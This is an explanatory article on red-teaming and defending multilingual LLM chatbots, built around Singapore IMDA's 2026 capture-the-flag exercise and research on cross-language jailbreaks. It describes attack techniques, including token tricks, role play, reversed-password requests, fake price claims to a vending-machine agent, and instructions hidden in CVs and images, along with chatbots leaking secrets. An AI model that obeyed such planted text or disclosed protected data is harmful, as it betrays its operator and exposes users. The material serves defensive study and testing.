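# Protecting multilingual chatbots: intent classifiers, zero-trust execution and language-specific hardening

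## What is a multilingual chatbot, and how can it fail?

A multilingual chatbot is a program that answers written messages in more than one language. Most now run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Banks, shops and government offices usually offer the public an LLM application rather than a model alone. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around a model, with its own instructions, data, tools and filters.

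Such applications often protect data and follow their operator's rules less reliably in some languages than in others. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, had more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries attack simulated chatbots in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published that June, recommends several defences. One is an intent classifier, a separate model that labels the purpose of a message before the main model acts on it. Another is zero-trust execution, in which ordinary software checks every action the model requests before allowing it. IMDA also recommends language-specific hardening, which means training, calibrating and attacking the application separately in each language it supports.

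### The path of one message

Suppose a customer in Phnom Penh writes in Khmer to an online shop's chatbot and asks for a refund on a late order. In a fully equipped application the message goes through these stages:

1. The application receives the message, together with the earlier turns of the conversation.
2. An input check examines the message before the main model does. The intent classifier works here. It might label the message a refund request and pass it on, or label it an attempt to extract data and stop it.
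3. The application assembles the prompt, the full text that the model will read. The system prompt comes first and holds the operator's instructions, for example to be polite and to discuss only orders. The application then adds data that it has looked up, such as the refund policy and the customer's order record. Engineers call this lookup retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
4. The model reads all of this and writes a continuation.
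5. The continuation may be a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, here to refund order 1182. Zero-trust execution acts at this point: ordinary code checks whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer and whether the policy allows a refund. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model continues.
6. An output filter checks the reply for passwords, other people's addresses and similar material.
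7. The customer reads the reply.

Language-specific hardening changes the model, the input check and the output filter rather than adding a separate stage. Most of the work happens before release. Developers train and calibrate these parts on text from native speakers, and red teamers (people who look for a system's weaknesses with the owner's permission) attack the system in each language in turn.

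Many applications lack some of these parts. A chatbot without tools, for example, has nothing for zero-trust execution to check. An agent is at the other extreme, an application in which the model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results.

### Three kinds of failure

Data leakage is the full or partial disclosure of information that the application should protect. The shop's chatbot might reveal another customer's address, or a password that a developer put in the system prompt. A translated or reversed copy counts too, since the reader can rebuild the original. The information may come from the prompt, as in these cases, or from the model's memory of its training text. A developer can quickly delete a password from a prompt, but cannot easily delete a phone number from a trained model.

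An unauthorised action is one that the user had no right to make the application take. One of IMDA's test applications was a vending machine with an assistant that could sell drinks through a tool. Testers told the assistant that the price had dropped to an amount they could afford. The model called the purchase tool, and the software dispensed the drink because nothing outside the model checked the real price. IMDA recorded these cases as leaks because each successful purchase released a hidden code that earned the tester points, but the underlying fault was an unauthorised action.

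The third failure is harmful or off-task content. A model may explain how to build a weapon or give dangerous advice, and a shop's chatbot may write school essays. This can happen without an attacker. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a model that presented toxic local products as safe when it answered in Hausa.

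The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers' goals in much the same way, into privacy compromise, integrity violation (making the system perform incorrectly to suit the attacker) and misuse enablement. It adds a fourth goal, putting the service out of action.

A safeguard against one failure may do nothing about another. A model can learn to refuse questions about explosives no matter who asks, but that approach doesn't work for questions about order 1182, because only the customer who placed the order should get an answer. The system has to check who the user is against the shop's account database, since the words of the message don't establish it.

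### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from a user or a document that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when a third party plants it in something the application will read, such as a web page or an email. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the model follows it.

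A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Usage of the term varies. NIST classes jailbreaks among direct prompting attacks. An earlier NIST edition filed them under prompt injection, and the software developer Simon Willison objected to this in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note from January 2024. The two terms can be separated by whether the prompt defeats the model maker's training, which is a jailbreak, or the application operator's instructions, which is a prompt injection. Someone who gets the shop assistant to ignore its instructions and write a harmless poem has injected a prompt without jailbreaking the model.

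Prompt injection works because, as NIST notes, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Older software had a similar weakness to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent place to separate the two, because a model only predicts what comes next in a run of text.

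Developers use role tags to mark which parts of a prompt come from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give some roles more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. They then ran the probes on a conversation in which text in the style of the model's own reasoning was placed under the user's tag. The probes still gave that text an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning, the same as under the correct tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

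Training and labelling still help. In the same study, most models followed ordinary planted commands in no more than 2% of attempts, but the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% when the planted text imitated a more trusted role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into misusing its powers. David C therefore advises designers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

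The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, gives similar advice in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranks first for the third year running, although it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says fewer clean cases become public because security teams fight prompt injection hard. That is plausible, but it means the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than a count of damage.

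### Tokens, scripts and mixed languages

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each token into a number. A common English word is often one token, but a word in Khmer script may take several, and a random password usually breaks into many irregular pieces.

High-resource languages, such as English, Chinese and German, have plenty of text available for training models. Low-resource languages, such as Khmer and Swahili, have little. Even languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Swahili and Hausa, can be low-resource. The labels are also relative, since a developer who collects more Thai text for one model makes Thai better resourced for that model only.

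Romanised text is text in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script. Many Hindi speakers type this way on their phones, often without any fixed spelling. The same sentence in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, gives the model quite different tokens, so a classifier that works on one version may do badly on the other. (Malay and Vietnamese already use Latin letters, and the term does not apply to their ordinary spelling.)

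Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one message or conversation. Attackers can use it to spread a request across languages, and IMDA advises developers to test for this. But Lemofouet and colleagues note that people in much of Africa normally talk this way, so a filter that treated every mixed message as suspect would block ordinary customers.

### Counting attacks and mistakes

Suppose the shop tests its intent classifier on 1,000 Khmer messages, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless.

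| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier catches (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks (80 out of 125, or 64%). The attack success rate measures the whole application, not the classifier. If the main model leaks data in 8 of the 20 attacks that get through, the attack success rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%.

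Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, so it will be lower in real use than on a test set with a high proportion of attacks. If one real message in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 messages contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless messages. The same classifier flags 80 of the attacks and 4,995 of the harmless messages, so its precision is below 2%.

An attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. IMDA divided successes by the total number of attempts its testers made. An attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once than this per-attempt rate. At 8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give about a 57% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact chance would differ, but it would still rise with repeated attempts.

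In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions from 100 English documents, hid one invented piece of personal data in each, and attacked it in five languages with three kinds of query per document. Their input check, a language model instructed to block or allow each query, blocked 76.7% of the Swahili attacks. Yet of the 17 documents that leaked in Swahili without the check, 7 still leaked with it, because one successful query was enough to leak a document. When the researchers used a different model as the input check, it blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 attacks. But every query in the test was an attack, so a check that blocked everything would have had a perfect score, and the researchers could not measure a false positive rate.

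### Harmful content and data leakage

Much of the published evidence on languages and safety concerns harmful content. Lemofouet and colleagues define a safe model as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful, and most of the work they review tests whether a model refuses a harmful request. In one early example, a 2023 experiment on GPT-4, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages had a 79% success rate, against less than 15% for high-resource languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) likewise describes existing multilingual benchmarks as treating safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal. IMDA's exercise tested data leakage, and results for harmful content do not automatically hold for data leakage, or the reverse.

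In the audit by Li and colleagues, the language at greatest risk depended on which defences were running. With only an output filter in place, English queries extracted the hidden name or address from 35 of 40 documents, and Swahili queries from 17. To leak anything, a chatbot must find the right document and copy from it correctly, and it did both less well when the question was not in English. After the input check was added, English, Chinese and German queries extracted nothing, while Arabic queries still succeeded on 3 documents and Swahili queries on 7.

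The study is small, and it used one modest model to translate, check and answer. Only the gap between English and Swahili was clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers also counted only exact copies, so they may have missed names that the chatbot wrote in another script. IMDA's testers, who wrote their own prompts, had more success in regional languages than in English with three of their four types of attack.

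Even for harmful requests, a pattern found in chat may not hold in other settings. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents in seven languages over conversations of several turns and found that jailbreaks were not consistently more successful in languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tested whether attacks could extract personal details that seven models had memorised from English training text. Attacks in French, Italian, Spanish and German recovered some details from every model, but English attacks always recovered the most, probably because English prompts are most similar to the training text that contained the details.

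## What did Singapore's 2026 red-teaming exercise find and recommend?

IMDA ran the exercise in Singapore from 19 to 21 January 2026 with Terra Systems, a company that builds and secures computer systems. In an earlier exercise in late 2024, testers from nine countries had looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models. Of the successful prompts, 69.4% were in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The 2026 exercise tested whole applications, rather than models alone, for data leakage.

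### The seven applications

Institutes in the 14 countries nominated the testers, who knew both English and a regional language and came from fields such as AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. After a training session, they took part in a three-hour contest, half in English and half in a regional language. The regional half covered 12 languages: Burmese, Chinese, Filipino, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Lao, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore all tested Malay.

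The exercise was a capture-the-flag contest, a common format in computer security. Each application held a hidden code, the flag, and testers scored by extracting and submitting it. Every tester had different flags, so they could not score by copying each other. An easy application was worth up to 450 points and a hard one up to 500, and the value fell as more testers solved it. The rules barred teamwork and brute force (trying a very large number of guesses).

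The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 and SEA-LION, two open models that anyone can download. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built SEA-LION on Gemma 3 for Southeast Asian languages. Both models have 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. IMDA gave each country one model, depending on which languages the models officially support, and did not tell the testers which they had. Translation software produced the regional versions of the applications, and the partner institutes reviewed them.

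| Application | Difficulty | Task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyGPT | Easy | General chat | A secret in the system prompt, with no real safeguards |
| GPT101 | Easy | Chat, while guarding a password | Three layers of protection that missed disguised requests and answers |
| Vending Machine | Easy | Selling drinks through a tool | No check on the price outside the model |
| AI-Coder | Medium | Writing and running Python code | The code could take control of the computer it ran on |
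| AI-Researcher | Medium | Fetching and summarising web pages | It could also fetch private internal addresses |
| Genie-MCP | Hard | Handling files | Gaps in the checks on file locations and forbidden words |
| AIAP | Hard | Processing invoices | Instructions hidden in an image became readable when the software shrank it |

AI-Coder, AI-Researcher and Genie-MCP had faults that security engineers know from ordinary software. AI-Coder, for example, ran its code in a container, which should be sealed off from the rest of the computer, but the container could access the program that controls all the containers on the machine. This kind of fault exists whatever language the user writes in.

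Every tester captured at least one flag in English and at least one in a regional language. Only six captured all fourteen.

### Success rates in English and in regional languages

IMDA sorted the testers' techniques into four categories:

- Linguistic asymmetry means that an application treats the same request differently in different languages. An attacker looks for a language, dialect or phrasing in which the application fails to recognise what the request is for.
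- Token sensitivity means that a model's behaviour depends on the exact tokens in the text. A misspelt or encoded word breaks into different tokens from the ordinary word, so a rule that works for the ordinary word may fail.
- Social and cultural bypasses use politeness, role play, phrases of authority or local custom to make a request look legitimate.
- Instructional displacement via contextual framing hides the request inside a task, such as analysing code or processing a system notice. The model carries out the task and neglects the operator's rules.

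The table gives the share of attempts in each category that succeeded.

| Category | English | Regional languages | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | 48.15% | 58.90% | +10.75 |
| Token sensitivity | 21.59% | 52.54% | +30.95 |
| Social and cultural bypasses | 37.56% | 26.26% | −11.30 |
| Instructional displacement | 46.28% | 47.25% | +0.97 |

Token attacks succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. Linguistic asymmetry attacks also succeeded more often in regional languages, but the gap was about a third as large. Instructional displacement worked about equally well in both, and social and cultural attacks worked less often in regional languages.

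IMDA describes the English applications more favourably than its results justify. It says they were "able to effectively identify the underlying intent" in the linguistic asymmetry category, where 48.15% of attempts succeeded. It also says they "consistently prioritised internal safety guardrails" in the instructional displacement category, where 46.28% succeeded. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), an article based on interviews with IMDA staff, goes further and calls the applications "far more secure" in English. A simple average of the four rates is about 38% for English and 46% for regional languages, which suggests a moderate difference overall, though it ignores how many attempts each category had.

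The small gap for instructional displacement may be related to the applications tested. IMDA lists this category among the most successful for six of the seven applications, including all four of medium or high difficulty. When the flaw was in ordinary software, a tester only had to get the model to pass on a technical request, and the language of the request may have made little difference.

The reversed gap is harder to explain, and IMDA does not discuss it. Its examples suggest different explanations. Testers from Singapore found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, while a Japanese tester succeeded with a very formal request that failed in English. The Japanese tester asked for BabyGPT's system prompt, and the model's reply shows that this prompt described security as no concern and the user as completely trustworthy. An application with such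 instructions could easily leak its prompt without any cultural cue.

The categories also overlap. IMDA's social and cultural bypasses include a Burmese message that posed as an emergency notice to the vending machine, while its instructional displacement cases include a Chinese message claiming that an emergency had changed the price. Moving a few such cases between the two categories would change both rates.

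### How far the rates can be compared

IMDA reports the rates to two decimal places but gives neither the number of attempts behind them nor confidence intervals, which show how far a figure might be off by chance. If testers made 100 independent attempts at linguistic asymmetry in English and 100 in regional languages, the 95% confidence interval for the 10.75-point gap would run from about −3 to +24 points, so there might be no real gap. With 1,000 attempts in each group, it would run from about 6 to 15 points. The interval for the token sensitivity gap would be far from zero in either case. Attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, so the true intervals would probably be wider.

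The regional rates are averages over countries, according to a note that does not cover the English rates, so the two columns may measure slightly different things. Such an average counts every country equally, however many attempts its testers made. If one country's testers succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and another's in 100 of 500, the average of the two rates would be 55%, but the success rate across all attempts would be only 21%. The regional averages also count Malay three times and hide any differences between languages such as Khmer and Chinese.

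Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, because the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the rival had one. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

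IMDA avoided that mistake by counting every attempt. But its testers chose their own attacks, and those who had captured a flag had little reason to attack the same application again. An application breached on the first attempt therefore adds one success to the total, while one that is harder to breach may add dozens of failures. The rates depend partly on which applications testers attacked and how long they kept trying, and both may have differed between English and the regional languages.

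A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so capture-the-flag scoring avoids the errors that arise in many jailbreak studies when another model judges whether an attack has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail in 50% of attacks. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each could still yield failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other if it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. However, capture-the-flag scoring does not count partial leaks.

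The testers may also have been better at attacking in their own language. In its report on the 2024 exercise, IMDA acknowledged that language competence had influenced the results to some extent. In 2026, both halves used the same applications, so a tester who had solved one in the first half already knew what to try in the second. IMDA does not state whether the English or the regional half came first. A clumsily translated "do not reveal" rule may also protect a secret less well than the English original, in which case the results would show a weakness in the translation as well as in the model.

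One of the two models, SEA-LION, was a weak starting point for a secure application. AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) says the version used in the exercise has "not been aligned for safety" and advises developers to do their own safety training. AI Singapore had not tested it against adversarial prompts either. IMDA mentions neither point and does not report any extra training. This version is also compressed, so it needs about 17 gigabytes of memory instead of 51. AI Singapore found that compression reduced performance by less than 0.5%, but it tested general language skills and instruction following, not security.

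The model card lists most of the regional languages in the exercise, but not Hindi, Japanese or Korean, so testers in India, Japan and South Korea probably attacked Gemma. If so, differences between countries could come from the model as much as from the language. Results from two models of this size are also a poor guide to much larger models, or to models trained to resist prompt injection.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can be useful without measuring anything, as an "existence proof" that a system can fail in a certain way. The exercise is strong evidence of that kind, since testers extracted flags in English and all 12 regional languages, but it is much weaker evidence of how much security drops from one language to another.

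### The Khmer examples

In IMDA's most extreme example of a language gap, one participant extracted the data from an application on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. One person's result is not enough to generalize about Khmer, and IMDA's two published accounts of it differ. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, reports 58 techniques over 1.09 hours in English and instant success with one technique in Khmer. It quotes a different prompt for each language. In English, the participant argued with the application about its own instructions, while in Khmer the participant asked a simple question. According to the June report, the participant asked the same simple question in both languages. If the prompts did differ, the comparison mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the wording.

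Luck may also have been a factor. In the IMDA report, Cambodian testers asked BabyGPT the same Khmer question twice, with only the flag changed. The first reply was a general offer of help. The second contained the whole flag, followed by a request not to tell anyone, so the model had repeated the operator's restriction along with the secret.

IMDA suggests that the random characters in the flag broke into irregular tokens and weakened the instruction not to reveal it. This is possible, but two runs cannot separate the effect of the flag from chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Running each version many times could show whether the flag made a difference. Darshini Ramiah, a senior manager at IMDA, told GovInsider that the team cannot definitively say which tokens or sentence patterns caused such differences.

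In another pair of attacks, Cambodian testers tried to get the password "SUNFLOWER" out of GPT101. In Khmer, the tester posed as a language learner, and the application gave the full password. In English, the tester asked indirectly for hints. IMDA recorded the result as "no leak", but the reply linked the password to something a gardener might cultivate and to "vibrant growth and beauty". A person could guess the password from these hints in a few tries, so this was a partial leak. The pair doesn't show that the language made the difference, because the requests also differed, and IMDA itself calls the Khmer one "arguably more nuanced".

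Vietnamese testers solved their easy applications within 30 minutes and then tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other regional languages, such as Malay. The prompts worked less well there, and IMDA concludes that each language has its own weaknesses. But a Malay application doesn't normally receive Vietnamese text, and this mismatch could also explain the result. A better test would have a Malay speaker rewrite the successful prompts in natural Malay.

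### GPT101 and its three layers

GPT101 already had some commonly recommended security protections: strict instructions, a keyword filter, and a second AI model that monitored the conversation for suspicious behaviour. IMDA still classed it as easy, and testers got the password out. They could ask for it in an altered form, switch to another language, or have the model hide it in a story or poem that the second model would not recognise as a leak. Malaysian testers, for instance, asked for passwords as a reversed list of characters.

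The Khmer leak contained the English word "SUNFLOWER" undisguised, so ordinary software could have found it with an exact-match search, regardless of the surrounding language. IMDA does not explain why the keyword filter let it through, though the filter may have checked only the user's messages. GPT101 is evidence that three layers can all miss the same attack. It does not establish how much each layer helps, because IMDA does not report how many attacks each one stopped.

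### The six recommendations

IMDA suggests six measures for developers to consider. The exercise did not test them, so its success rates cannot show how much any of them would help. For example, testers did not attack the same application with and without an intent classifier.

For the intent classifier, IMDA suggests labels such as data extraction, jailbreak and request for personal data. It advises developers to train the classifier on messages that have the same purpose but differ in language, slang and politeness. The classifier should also assess the whole conversation, since an attacker can split a request into messages that each look harmless. IMDA recommends the classifier as a defence against linguistic asymmetry, social and cultural bypasses and instructional displacement.

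An instruction hierarchy uses role tags to rank the operator's instructions above the user's text. Developers can also train the model to treat the tagged instructions as fixed, whatever authority a user claims. IMDA recommends this approach to counter social and cultural bypasses and instructional displacement, and writes that it "blocks authority manipulation". "Reduces" would be more accurate, because text that imitated a more trusted role often succeeded in tests by Ye and colleagues.

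Zero-trust execution is meant for attacks that misuse tools, which IMDA counts as a form of instructional displacement. The advice has three parts:

1. Software removes anything from the user's message that imitates a tool call.
2. A check rejects any tool call without an internal label showing that it came from the system.
3. The model writes only a structured request, and separate software compares this request with the security policy before carrying it out.

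The vending machine's model made the purchase call itself, so only the third part could have stopped the sale, and only if the software had access to the real price. The third part could also help with AI-Coder and AI-Researcher if the policy covered what code may do and which addresses the application may fetch. The other five measures do little about those two faults, which need tighter permissions and network limits.

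For token sensitivity, IMDA recommends repeated-run testing and output filters. Developers send the same prompt many times, along with versions that are slightly reworded, encoded differently or written in regional languages. They look for prompts that the application sometimes refuses and sometimes obeys, improve the filters, and run the prompts again. The testing finds leaks but relies on the filters to block them.

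IMDA advises developers to combine two kinds of output filter. A pattern-based filter looks for known secrets and formats, such as passwords. A context-aware check uses rules or a trained model to assess the reply's meaning, so it can also catch a secret that the main model has paraphrased, encoded or split across the text. Only a context-aware check could catch leaks like the hints about the sunflower.

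To harden chatbots for each language, IMDA advises developers to use text from that language rather than rely on English habits. It also wants native speakers to help design the safety measures and to watch for harmful requests expressed through hints, honorifics or local signs of authority. It advises red teamers to rewrite attacks in the natural style of each language. As another example of why this matters, IMDA staff told GovInsider about a Thai bank's staff-benefits chatbot that strayed into investment advice when testers wrote in Thai.

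IMDA recommends hardening against linguistic asymmetry, social and cultural bypasses and instructional displacement. That list omits token sensitivity, even though it had by far the largest gap between English and regional languages. IMDA's two recommended measures for token sensitivity cover regional languages as one of several kinds of variation. A developer starting with the largest gap would therefore have to test token attacks separately in each language and check whether the output filter recognises secrets in each script.

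In October 2026, IMDA published a guide that advises developers testing AI agents to examine the agents' actions throughout a task as well as their final answers. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Singapore also accredited the first five firms to test AI applications for businesses.

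## Why are safeguards weaker in some languages?

IMDA's exercise could show that applications leaked more often in some languages, but not why. Researchers have proposed five main causes, which they have tested mostly on harmful requests rather than data leakage:

- Developers do little safety training in the language, so the model has seen few examples of refusals in it.
- The model understands the language less well and misses the purpose of a request.
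- The software that cuts text into tokens splits the language into many unfamiliar pieces.
- The test prompts contain translation errors, so part of the gap is a measurement error.
- A concept that is plainly harmful in one culture is unfamiliar or less threatening in another.

### An item response model of safety

An overall attack success rate mixes these causes together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of them with item response theory, a method that examiners use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the student is a language model, the question is a harmful prompt, and a correct answer is a safe one. The formula is:

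P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is the model's general safety.
- δ (delta) adjusts that safety for one language. A negative value is a deficit.
- β (beta) is the prompt's difficulty in English. A difficult prompt is one that models often fail to answer safely.
- γ (gamma) is the language's difficulty, the same for every model and prompt.
- τ (tau) is the prompt-specific gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.
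- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers come close to 100%. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

The table uses an invented model with θ = 2.0 and an invented prompt with β = 0.6 and α = 1.5, and adds the Swahili terms one at a time.

| Case | Value in square brackets | Multiplied by α | Probability of a safe answer |
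|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4 | 2.10 | 89% |
| Swahili, with δ = −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Also γ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 79% |
| Also τ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 65% |

The chance of an unsafe answer rises from 11% to 35%. Half of the drop inside the brackets comes from τ, so a developer would first check how this prompt reads in Swahili. If δ were the largest term, the model's training in Swahili would be a more likely cause.

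The answers alone cannot determine all these values, because raising γ by 0.1 and lowering τ by 0.1 for every prompt leaves every probability the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and held their gaps close to zero. When they tested this method on simulated data with a mix of gaps like the one in their real data, up to 27% of the chosen anchors had gaps. In the hardest simulation, where half the prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, the method chose worse anchors than random selection. The estimates of τ therefore depend partly on the researchers' assumptions.

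### When English is the weakest language

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each configuration 315 harmful prompts, ten times in each of ten languages, and collected 1.9 million responses. The languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese.

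The prompts came from MultiJail, a collection introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). That study found that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content unintentionally. Using the same prompts on mostly newer models, Zhang and colleagues found the highest overall rate of unsafe answers in English.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 did worst in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so the count of 22 overstates the evidence, but the proportion was similar (6 of 16) when the researchers counted each model once.

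Zhang and colleagues found that Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. They checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it misunderstood the prompts, but found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of the responses they audited. Removing those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. The researchers do not know the cause, but suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

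A language can be a weak point for one model and not for another. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often models refused harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, one of the two models in IMDA's exercise, refused 71.9% in English and between 74.9% and 93.0% in the Indian languages. Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English but between 63.8% and 76.4% in the Indian languages.

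### Why a 79-language study found a larger gap

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For prompts that a model had answered safely in English, Migone measured how often the translated version produced an unsafe answer. This bypass rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 30 of 100 prompts in English and to 25 in Swahili. If 14 of those 25 were among the 70 it answered safely in English, the bypass rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%, even though the model is safer overall in Swahili. The bypass rate includes only prompts that the model answered safely in English, so it cannot show that English is the weaker language. It still matters for security because it measures how often an attacker who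 fails in English could succeed by translating the same request.

Chance can also raise a bypass rate. A model that gave an unsafe answer 20% of the time, to any prompt in any language, would have a bypass rate of 20% even though language had no effect. Sending the English prompts a second time would show how much of the rate comes from chance. Repetition is especially useful in low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more from one run to the next. Migone also found that nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of applying the English condition, although their responses stayed the same.

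The choice of languages matters too. All of Migone's languages except English are low-resource, while Zhang and colleagues included Chinese, Italian and Korean. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) notes that studies also apply the label differently, with some classing Swahili as low-resource and others as mid-resource.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company article on what appears to be an earlier version of Migone's study, says commercial translation software produced the prompts. It reports 60% to 90% higher odds of an unsafe answer in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate in the other two families would be about 29% to 32%. But Migone warns that translation degeneracy (translations that have broken down) confounds the ranking of families,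 so some families may look unsafe partly because the software translates them badly. The differences between models in this ranking remained after every control Migone applied.

Newer models may show no gap between languages on an ordinary test. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in all four test languages, including English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 points lower across the four languages than in English alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Including English in the four-language score slightly understates the gap. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash would score about 0.49. Harder attacks might also reveal differences between languages in the models with perfect scores.

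### The refusal direction

Some researchers look for the causes inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The refusal direction is the direction from the average point for prompts the model answers to the average point for prompts it refuses. Some studies instead define it using the average points for harmless and harmful prompts.

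*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) summarises earlier research on how models refuse requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from a model's internal activity suppressed refusals, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that the direction taken from English also controlled refusal in other languages. But harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, so the same mechanism received a weaker signal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply.

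Minionese contains 385 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure, in 18 languages. Ifebi and colleagues sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training text and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of translated prompts rose from about 8% in the top tier to nearly 80% in the bottom one.

The researchers then trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Turkish, Hindi and Swahili. The models therefore often had the information to identify a harmful request but did not refuse it. In Yoruba and Zulu, from the bottom tier, scores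 approached 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests that those layers no longer encoded the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

The probes may have separated harmful from harmless prompts by vocabulary, since the paired prompts differ by only a few words, such as "violence" and "peace". *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the separation gets worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless examples resemble harmful ones. In Llama and Aya, languages with a stronger signal for recognising harm had a weaker refusal signal, but in Qwen they had a stronger one.

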